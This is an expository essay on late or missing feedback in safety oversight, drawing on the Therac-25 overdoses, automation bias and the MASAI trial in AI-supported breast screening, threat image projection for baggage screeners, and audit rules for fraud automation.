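Operators at other clinics also pressed on after warnings. In an interview in *Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools*, an experienced radiotherapy technologist who had used an earlier AECL machine said that operators under pressure to treat patients quickly might clear one fault after another and deliver a dose in 12 parts. Hers is one anonymous account, but it fits the testimony from the lawsuits. To get operators to stop for warnings, a clinic would have needed far fewer harmless ones and a physicist with time to respond to the rest.

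### What the manufacturer learned

AECL received reports from several clinics, so it could have learned faster than any one of them. In June 1985, the physicist in Marietta asked the company whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, its engineers replied that it could not. The patient sued that autumn, but AECL still did not investigate.

AECL did investigate the accident in Hamilton. The machine there had stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing P, with the same result, until the machine suspended treatment after the fifth attempt. The company could not reproduce the failure, but suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position. It found that an error in one switch could give the computer an ambiguous reading, and changed the design so that the computer could tolerate such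 an error.

This was a real weakness, but AECL had no proof that the weakness had caused the accident. AECL wrote in its report that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". Leveson and Turner think that a software error was more likely, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those at Yakima in 1987. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also thought that the same fault had probably caused both accidents.

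AECL nevertheless claimed that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", the factor of 100,000 that reassured Yakima. It based this figure on an analysis of the new design rather than on treatment results, which could not have confirmed it anyway. If the old machine had given an overdose once in 10,000 treatments, the new rate would be one in a billion. To support that rate with 95% confidence, clinics would need about 3 billion treatments without an overdose. Eleven machines, each treating 30 patients a day for 250 days a year, would take more than 36,000 years to deliver that many.

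Evidence against the claim came much sooner, with the accident at Yakima about three months after the modifications, but AECL did not count it. The company told the hospital there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about Hamilton. The Tyler physicist said AECL gave him the same assurance in March. Each clinic therefore judged its own injury as an isolated case. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that in later accidents, too, engineers and managers often kept believing a risk assessment after events had shown it to be wrong.

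In September 1985, after the Hamilton accident, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position. In November, Canada's radiation regulator also asked for one, and for dose-rate faults to suspend treatment. AECL did not install the device then, and instead of removing the option to continue, it cut the number of retries from five to three.

The position device would probably have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable matched the operator's corrected entry but the beam settings were wrong. Suspending treatment would have spared the March patient the second exposure but not the first.

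After the April accident, AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the switch beneath it. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers. AECL and the FDA then spent months negotiating wider changes. An AECL manager said these changes would have prevented the 1987 accident, but nobody had installed them yet. By then AECL had known for nine months that the software could cause a fatal overdose, so the delay was in the response. In February 1987, the FDA and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop using the machine routinely.

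### What an independent dose measurement would have changed

At Tyler, a separate detector read after each attempt would have given the operator a reason not to press P. It would not have prevented the initial exposure, because the patient had already received a massive dose by the time the machine shut off the beam, about 0.3 seconds later. In Hamilton, if the total of 13,000 to 17,000 rads came equally from the five attempts, stopping after the first would have cut the dose to a fifth, or 2,600 to 3,400 rads, which is still more than ten times the dose in a typical session.

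A dose measurement would also have settled, on the day of treatment, whether heating pads or electric shocks had caused the injuries. Staff in Marietta could have shown AECL a measured dose, which is harder to dismiss than a burn. But a measurement would not have identified the cause of an overdose. The clinic in Hamilton suspected an overdose within three days, but AECL then fixed what was probably the wrong component, and four more patients were injured.

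The detector would also need a wide enough range. When Hager first measured the Tyler fault, he got 804 rads, then realised that his chamber had become saturated. After adjustments, he measured more than 4,000 rads, and AECL later measured 25,000.

The 1987 accident at Yakima left an independent record by chance, because the operator had forgotten to remove a sheet of film from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another sheet with the turntable in the field-light position, and the two appeared to match. This helped show within days where the turntable had been, which the staff had been unable to establish after the 1985 accident.

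AECL's final changes included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The old system had waited for three high readings in a row. The circuit was better at preventing harm than a measurement that someone reads afterwards, because it did not depend on the software or the operator's judgement.

### Measuring doses and sharing incidents today

Many clinics now measure the dose during treatment, a practice called in vivo dosimetry. *In-vivo dosimetry using electronic portal imaging in online-adaptive radiotherapy for rectal cancer* (2026) explains that this practice can detect errors in dose calculation, patient positioning and machine settings. A common method uses an imaging panel behind the patient to record the radiation that passes through the body.

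*Results of an international survey of SunCHECK Patient users* (Haughey, Biggar and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 2022 from 64 centres that use one commercial system for these checks. For most kinds of treatment, centres usually measured only the first session, which can catch a mistake in the treatment plan before it recurs in later sessions. In a fatal accident in New York, described in *Determining optimal transit dosimetry gamma parameter values* (2025), a plan lost the settings that shape the beam, and staff discovered this only after three sessions. Measuring the first session could have limited the error to one session.

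First-session checks are much less effective against an occasional machine fault. The Hamilton overdose happened at the patient's 24th session, and the March overdose at Tyler happened at the patient's ninth. Measuring every session would cover such faults, but almost two-thirds of the centres said they would need more staff or time to measure more often. False alarms are also a problem. When centres ranked what their measurements most often detected, false positives accounted for 12% and deviations without an identified cause for 11%.

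Clinics also share incident reports more systematically. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) collects voluntary reports from every National Health Service radiotherapy provider, including errors that staff caught before treatment. UKHSA's *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report* (2026) covers 25,831 events from 2024 and 2025, of which 97% had little or no effect on patients. Equipment and computer failures rose from 10.3% of reports in 2021 to 17.0% in 2025. A single clinic might not notice this trend. However, individual providers submitted between 12 and 2,242 reports, so a low count may reflect poor reporting rather than safe treatment.

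UKHSA's *Advancing safer radiotherapy* (2025) also recommends that clinics treat patients as active participants in safety, which would give more weight to a complaint like the one in Marietta. Reporting is less complete elsewhere. In *Radiotherapy medical physics in the Philippines* (2025), 19 of 22 respondents said their clinic tracked incidents internally, but only seven reported them to the International Atomic Energy Agency's shared system.

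## Breast cancer screening with AI

Most of the patients overdosed by the Therac-25 felt the injury at once, but a woman feels nothing when someone misreads her mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If a radiologist wrongly agrees with an AI system that the image shows no cancer, the woman gets a normal result and may find a lump two years later.

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screen. England screens women every three years. Its national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), reports about nine cancers detected at screening and three interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened. Most interval cancers do not result from mistakes, since in about 80% of cases the earlier mammogram showed no visible cancer. In another 13%, the signs were so subtle that most readers (the radiologists and other specialists who interpret the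 images) would have missed them. Most readers would have detected the remaining 7%.

### What readers learn, and when

False alarms are discovered quickly. When a reader recalls a healthy woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy, the tests usually show within weeks that she does not have cancer.

News of a missed cancer takes much longer to reach the reader. The woman usually has to notice symptoms and get a diagnosis, and the clinic that diagnoses her must then tell the screening service. A companion guide, *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, allows six months from the diagnosis for a review of her earlier images. The reader may therefore learn of the mistake three and a half years after making it.

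Some readers never learn of their errors. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* that clinical audits mainly inform screening services rather than individual radiologists. Some American facilities can follow up the women they recall but cannot count the cancers they missed, according to AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*. A slow-growing cancer may also go unnoticed until the next routine screen, when it counts as detected even if it was visible three years earlier.

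The two kinds of mistake also differ greatly in number. The Radiological Society of North America's report *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* gives an average UK recall rate of 4.56%. This rate and the English cancer rates together give a rough picture of 5,000 mammograms, the number a busy reader might interpret in a year.

| Result | Approximate number | When the reader could learn of it |
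|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 183 | Within weeks |
| Cancer detected at screening | 45 | Within weeks |
| Interval cancer that most readers would have detected | 1 | Up to three and a half years later |
| Interval cancer with subtle signs | 2 | Up to three and a half years later |
| Interval cancer with no visible sign | 12 | Up to three and a half years later |

Two people read each mammogram in the UK, so these results reflect more than one reader's decisions. Even so, a reader could learn of more than 180 false alarms for every clear miss.

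Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* receive monthly biopsy results and a quarterly personal report that includes the number of cancers they missed. However, that number can include only cancers detected by the time of the report.

### Why readers might recall too few women

A reader rarely feels certain, and has to decide how much suspicion justifies a recall. To minimise the total harm from both kinds of mistake, the reader should recall a woman when

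probability of cancer > harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed cancer).

Suppose a missed cancer does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. The reader should then send a woman for more tests if her risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. If the reader hears about every false alarm but only one missed cancer in five, and unconsciously weighs each kind of error by how often they hear about it, a missed cancer will seem only 9.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold then rises to 1 ÷ 10.8, or about 9%, and women whose risk is between 2% and 9% go home when they should have had more tests.

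AI advice could strengthen this effect. If a reader overrules a "no cancer" result and recalls the woman, the tests will usually show that the AI was right, because most recalled women are healthy. If the reader accepts the result, no test follows. The reader therefore gets frequent, prompt evidence against overruling the AI but very little against accepting its advice.

Services have a similar incentive. RSNA reports that the UK sets maximum recall rates of less than 7% for a first screen and less than 5% for later ones, but has no agreed minimum. UK screening units that recalled fewer women had more interval cancers. An overly high threshold for recall would produce this pattern, but the units may also have differed in other ways.

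Experiments confirm that feedback can move the threshold for reporting a cancer. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked 60 people without medical training to search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. Some participants received false reports that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. These participants missed fewer cancers than those without feedback but raised more false alarms, and they became no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, false alarms increased and misses did not fall.

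Prompt and complete feedback might not solve the problem either. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe earlier experiments in which people searching for rare targets became more reluctant to report one if they learned the right answer after every image. Their "nothing there" answers were nearly always correct, so the feedback encouraged them to keep giving that answer. In several tasks, withholding feedback removed this reluctance.

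Screening readers learn about false alarms early and misses late, and neither kind of experiment reproduces this pattern. Readers also know how serious a missed cancer is, and fear of missing one may lead them to recall more women. The expected rise in the threshold is plausible, but these experiments do not establish it.

### When the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong advice in mammography. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

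| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, so many of these errors would have caused false alarms rather than missed cancers. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

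A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real AI product. Ten readers from England's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases unaided and then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. With AI, they also looked at fewer points per second in these images.

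False alerts from the AI did less harm than missed cancers. Where the AI had marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' conclusion that suppliers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alerts. When the AI misses a cancer, readers have no mark to inspect.

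Other reader studies had mixed results. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found that AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, by 28%. Half of their cases had cancer, a far higher share than in normal screening. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that 12 radiologists were more accurate overall with AI. One of the researchers suggested that low AI scores had reassured them and helped them move faster through normal cases. This saves time when the score is right, but it could also lead a reader to overlook a cancer that the AI missed.

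Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In another trial, doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. That trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure how much the training helped.

### The MASAI trial

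Reader experiments can show that wrong advice is harmful, but they cannot show whether an AI system does more good than harm in routine screening. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Recruitment ran from April 2021 to December 2022.

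The AI system, Transpara 1.7, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images. The table combines the results from 2025 with the interval-cancer results from 2026, as reported by Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and Sánchez.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
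|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not increase significantly. Most of the additional invasive cancers, which can spread, were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

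There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), which is encouraging, though these comparisons were only descriptive.

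The trial found slightly fewer interval cancers with AI, and its results make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. This is strong evidence against the simplest prediction of harm, that readers would become careless whenever the AI found nothing. Such carelessness should have led to more interval cancers, especially because most examinations had one human reader instead of two.

Automation bias could still have been present. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, reports that AI missed between 2 and 12 cancers per 10,000 examinations, depending on the threshold. If AI lowered readers' sensitivity on 12 such cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the English experiment, readers would miss about four more of them. MASAI's AI group had about 14 more cancers detected per 10,000 women. These figures come from different systems and settings,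 but they show how AI can mislead readers when it is wrong and still improve screening overall.

The trial does not settle whether AI has slower effects on radiologists. Recruitment lasted 20 months, and nobody tested whether the radiologists would have read less well without AI afterwards. Sánchez reports one warning sign from colonoscopy. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those six months could explain the drop. In MASAI, dropping the second reader also removed some prompt feedback, because a disagreement between two readers alerts both of them on the day. The Australian radiologists described such disagreements as a useful way to learn.

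MASAI does not test feedback delay itself, since news of interval cancers was equally late in both groups.

### What programmes decided while they waited

In January 2021, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) investigated this question using old mammograms. The first women joined MASAI, a randomised trial, three months later. The trial's results on the question came in 2026, more than four and a half years after the first women joined, because researchers had to recruit enough women and then follow each of them for two years.

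In January 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* described the use of AI in routine German screening. Many Swedish regions had also begun using it by the time the final MASAI results appeared, according to Lund University.

These decisions had a reasonable basis, since radiologists were scarce, the AI group had more detected cancers, and false alarms had not risen significantly. But nobody could tell from the early figures how many interval cancers AI would prevent. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. At the most favourable end of the confidence interval, a 35% reduction, it would have had about 33 fewer. A programme that expected 29% more detections to produce a similar fall in interval cancers would have been too optimistic.

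The software also changed in the meantime. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with the newer version 2.1 on mammograms with known outcomes. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. A supplier or hospital that judged the update only by cancers detected at screening would have seen a clear improvement, but the update did not improve the results for cancers that readers had missed.

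Researchers can avoid part of the delay by running a new system on old mammograms from women whose outcomes they already know. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that Google's AI detected 25% of interval cancers in English research published in March 2026. However, the AI and a human reader disagreed more often than two humans did, so a third expert had to decide more cases. Tests on old images can measure an AI system's accuracy within days, but they cannot show whether readers will act on its marks or what readers will miss when it marks nothing.

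The final results have encouraged wider use. In July 2026, an expert panel wrote in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the results confirmed the role of AI-supported reading in future screening, but noted that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

### Returning missed cancers to readers

English screening services review the earlier mammograms of every woman with an interval cancer. Under *Breast screening*, at least two reviewers first examine these mammograms independently, without seeing the images taken at diagnosis. They record anything abnormal and how suspicious it looks. They then check the images taken at diagnosis to see whether the abnormality was in the same place as the cancer, and classify the original reading as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory.

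Hiding the later images reduces hindsight bias, but reviewers still know that the woman developed cancer. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, looked at 85 instances in which readers reviewed images they had originally passed as normal. In 53, the reader would now have recalled the woman. A high proportion was to be expected, because the researchers had selected cases in which reviewers could see signs of cancer. Some readers may have improved since the first reading, and others may have looked harder because they knew there was something to find.

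Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), Swiss reviewers judged that 37 of 119 interval cancers (31%) had been potentially visible, compared with about 20% in England. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020) reported that English units classified interval cancers differently. A reader could therefore get different feedback on the same mammogram depending on where it was reviewed.

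US facilities must review their missed cancers every year, according to *False-Negative Review from the Mammography Audit* (Garrett, Brodsky and colleagues, 2025). Such reviews can teach readers what subtle cancers look like. The English guidance reports that readers have improved their skills this way, but it gives no controlled comparison.

Reviews are less useful for judging one reader's accuracy. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 60 women whose cancer is detected at screening or diagnosed later as an interval cancer. If the reader's sensitivity is 75%, one year of readings gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 86%. Three years of readings narrow it to roughly 69% to 81%, but the data are complete only three years after the last reading. *Look how far we have come* also warns that audits can need several years of data to judge a reader against national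 standards.

### Practice cases with known answers

Test sets give readers immediate feedback. Readers interpret old mammograms whose outcomes the organisers already know, and then see which ones they got wrong. Britain introduced its scheme, PERFORMS, in 1991. Readers there must take part, and new sets of 60 cases are issued twice a year. Australia's scheme, BREAST, also uses sets of 60 cases, of which about 20 have cancer. A reader can finish a BREAST set in about two hours, according to *Radiologist Self-training*, and sees more cancers in that time than in several months of ordinary screening.

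Qenam and colleagues checked whether this practice improved real screening. They compared 41 Australian readers' detection rates in the two years before and after the year of their first test set. The median rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 examinations, an increase just short of statistical significance. Rates rose for 28 readers and fell for 13.

Chance could explain much of this. A reader with the group's median workload would find about 42 cancers in two years, and random variation alone would commonly change the rate by 12 per 10,000 between two such periods. The readers who improved had also started with lower rates than those who declined, which would be expected if both groups were returning towards their usual level. Earlier research by the same team is more persuasive because readers who used test sets improved relative to colleagues who did not. But readers who take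 test sets may differ from those who do not in other ways.

Part of the benefit may come from changing readers' threshold for recalling women. In Qenam and colleagues' study, the readers who later detected more cancers had found 92.5% of the cancers in the test set but correctly cleared only 66.5% of the healthy women. For the others, the figures were 85% and 83%. A programme can also raise the threshold. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, describe a British test set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls, and the recall rate was significantly lower after its use. The test set's designers therefore have to decide whether to prioritise reducing missed cancers or unnecessary recalls.

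Mixing known cancers into ordinary work, as airports do with planted images of weapons, can increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants in a simulated screening task found more cancers when researchers added such images, but in the second experiment false alarms almost tripled, to 20%. For readers who use AI, a test set would be more useful if it included cancers that the AI had missed, because they could promptly practice on the mistakes they otherwise learn about last.

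### Stand-in answers for late outcomes

A hospital that doesn't want to wait three years to find out how well its AI performs can use surrogate labels, which stand in for the real outcomes. For example, software might search later pathology, imaging or radiology reports and label each woman "cancer" or "no cancer". The hospital can then compare these labels with the AI's results.

When cancer is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make the AI appear to miss many more cancers than it does. Suppose 120 of 10,000 women have a cancer that is detected at screening or appears before the next screen, and the AI misses 30 of them. If the labelling software wrongly records 0.5% of the 9,880 healthy women as having cancer, it adds 49 false cases. Most of these would look like cancers the AI missed, so its apparent misses could rise from 30 to nearly 80.

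Labels can also make the AI look more accurate than it is, particularly if they come from radiologists who saw its advice, and the overestimate grows as they defer to it more. In the same example, the AI finds 90 of the 120 cancers, so its true sensitivity is 75%. Suppose the hospital uses the radiologists' own reports as the labels, and they confirm all 90. If they read independently and catch 71% of the 30 cancers that the AI missed, the reports will contain about 111 cancers, and the AI's apparent sensitivity will be 90 ÷ 111, or 81%. If its advice lowers their catch rate to 39%, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, the reports will contain only about 102 cancers, and its apparent sensitivity will be 88%.

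A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Sánchez describes an American system that used patients' past health costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated their need for extra care. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The system had predicted costs accurately, so checking its predictions against costs would not have exposed the problem.

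Hospitals can limit these errors by having some mammograms read without AI, checking a sample of labels by hand, and replacing each provisional label once the woman's outcome is known.

### When the advice changes the outcome

Even the real outcome can be hard to interpret, because the AI's advice may have changed it. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 under standard screening. *Interval cancers and duty of candour* cites evidence that detecting and treating high-grade in situ cancer is associated with fewer invasive interval cancers later.

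If a surgeon removes such a growth after the AI flags it, nobody can learn whether it would have become invasive in that woman, just as a lender can't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. The biopsy confirms a cancer, so the AI's alert counts as correct even if the growth would never have harmed her. A new model later trained on these records to predict invasive cancer could make the opposite mistake and classify the growths as harmless, because the women seldom developed invasive cancer after treatment that prevented it.

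A randomised trial can distinguish between these possibilities for groups of women, but not for an individual woman. Two years after screening, MASAI's AI group had 420 known cancers, including both screen-detected and interval cancers, and the standard group had 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, so most of the extra 65 are probably cancers that AI helped find earlier or that would otherwise never have been found. The standard group should catch up at later screens if AI found the cancers earlier, but the gap should persist if many would never have been found. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the researchers are still studying the next screening round and which interval cancers were visible in retrospect.

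## Substitutes for late feedback in baggage screening, fraud review and child welfare

Radiologists can practise on test sets while they wait to learn which cancers they missed. Supervisors in other fields also need substitutes for feedback that comes late or never. An airport screener may never see a real bomb, a fraud analyst may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a payment, and a child-welfare worker who decides against an investigation may never learn what happened to the child.

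### Fake weapons in real bags

Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle, which is older than airport security, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports typically project a fake threat onto 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe the three messages that can follow:

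- If the screener caught a projected threat, the message confirms it. The screener then inspects the bag again without the fake image, in case it also holds a real threat.
- If the screener missed a projected threat, a message appears once the time allowed for finding it has run out.
- If the screener raised an alarm and the software had projected nothing, the message reports this, and staff examine the bag further.

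*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software projected fake threats onto 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a screener who checks 1,000 bags sees 29 fake threats and, with a detection rate of 88%, learns of three or four misses. Without projections, the same screener would probably learn of none.

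The main alternative is a covert test, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Such tests are realistic but scarce. Buser and colleagues had an average of 1,072 projections but only 2.5 covert tests for each screener they could match.

Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing. The projections therefore measure a skill that matters at the checkpoint, but it takes many of them to measure it well. A screener who catches 88 of 100 projected threats could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from 80% to 93%. This uncertainty matters because European Union rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a minimum.

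Airports can also use the results to find problems that affect all screeners. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. Their hit rate fell by 2% at first, then declined faster as the shift went on. An airport could not have detected this decline by waiting for real bombs.

Although screeners received feedback within seconds, the agency responsible for them had incomplete data for years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that airports had failed to send projection results to a national database in every year it examined, partly because of incompatible software. GAO has since recorded its recommendation on this as implemented.

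### What screeners may learn from the fakes

Screeners benefit from projections only if they learn to find weapons rather than signs of a fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some images showed an object passing through the heel of a shoe or at an odd angle to everything around it. Others were technically sound but implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it.

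The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65% of images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when the software put the threat inside a bag. Airports could therefore project more threats into bags, but they should still project some into trays, because screeners might otherwise stop checking them carefully.

Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. Familiar images can also inflate the hit rate. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images in the library. The library consisted of two sets of about 1,000 images, with each set showing roughly 250 objects from four angles. The average screener saw 345 projections in six months, so if the software chose evenly, they would see the typical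 object more than once a year. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually, which may not have been enough to keep the library unfamiliar.

The rising hit rate also made the scores less useful for comparing screeners, because more scores were close to the maximum. To reach a common minimum standard of reliability, researchers needed 93 projections per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

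Another objection is that projections change how often screeners see threats. People are more likely to miss something they rarely encounter, so airports deliberately use projections to make threats more common. This should help screeners find real weapons if they cannot tell them from projected ones. Otherwise, screeners may become good at spotting fakes while real weapons remain as rare as before.

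More frequent threats could also make screeners raise more false alarms, as happened when researchers planted cancers in a simulated screening task. Buser and colleagues could not check for this because the software recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags contained ordinary violations such as large bottles of liquid. A rising hit rate could therefore be partly due to screeners being more willing to raise alarms.

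Screeners may learn the most worrying lesson from the third message, which tells them that the software projected nothing. Almost every bomb they find is a projection, so they may relax when they see this message and assume that the bag is safe. Yet it is the only message that can follow the discovery of a real bomb. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests alongside projections, so that screeners sometimes find a real object after seeing this message.

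The screeners in these two studies interpreted X-rays themselves rather than supervising an automated detector. Neither study compared them with colleagues who worked without projections, so neither shows how much the feedback improved detection. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) is more closely related to supervising automation. It is a US government plan for testing projections with a machine that searches checked bags for explosives. The machine cleared bags in which it found nothing suspicious and raised an alarm for the rest, and an operator then examined the images and decided whether the threat was real.

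With this division of work, projected threats can measure how well operators judge the machine's alarms, but not how many bombs the machine has cleared, because operators do not examine the bags it clears. To measure that, the airport would have to send test objects through the machine itself.

### Auditing payments at random

In fraud review, the company needs to know how often its automated system is wrong. A typical system gives each payment a score, approves low-scoring payments, blocks high-scoring ones and sends the rest to an analyst. The company learns of approved frauds weeks later, when customers complain. It may never learn whether a blocked payment was legitimate, just as a lender may never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

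Random audits remove one source of error in these records, which is that they depend on which customers happen to complain. If analysts investigate a randomly chosen 10% of approved payments, the share they find to be fraudulent is a fair estimate of the fraud rate among all approved payments at that time. But random selection doesn't shorten the wait for feedback if the analysts need weeks to establish whether a payment was fraudulent.

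Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a rule for deciding when such audits justify automation. An organisation first sets the highest error rate it will accept for approvals and another for blocks. Each period, it then considers a range of possible cut-off scores. For each cut-off, it:

1. Counts only randomly chosen audits that are old enough to have a conclusive result.
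2. Calculates the highest error rate that is plausible given those results.
3. Adds an allowance for how much the error rate may have risen since the audited payments.
4. Permits automation only if the total is within the limit, and sends everything else to analysts.

The allowance is necessary because old results alone cannot prove that a system is safe now. Deng shows this by comparing two scenarios with identical records, one in which every payment the system approves today is honest and one in which every payment it approves is fraudulent. The results that would distinguish them have not arrived, so the organisation has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

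### How many audits are enough

Suppose a company will let its system approve payments automatically if no more than 2% are fraudulent. If the true rate were 2%, the chance that n random audits would find no fraud would be 0.98ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the company needs 149 audits. If all 149 payments are honest, it can be 95% confident that the fraud rate was below 2% when customers made those payments.

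Older audits have to meet a stricter test. Suppose the company assumes that the fraud rate could rise by up to 0.05 percentage points a day. If the audited payments are 15 days old on average, the rate could have risen by 0.75 points, so the audits must show that it was below 1.25%. In general,

audits needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − (limit − allowance)),

rounded up, if none of them finds an error.

| Average age of audited payments | Allowance for change | Rate the audits must rule out | Error-free audits needed |
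|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 | 2% | 149 |
| 15 days | 0.75 points | 1.25% | 239 |
| 30 days | 1.5 points | 0.5% | 598 |
| 40 days | 2 points | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row shows that an organisation cannot always make up for late results by collecting more of them. Once the rate could have risen by the full 2 points, even a million perfect audits of old payments would not justify automation today.

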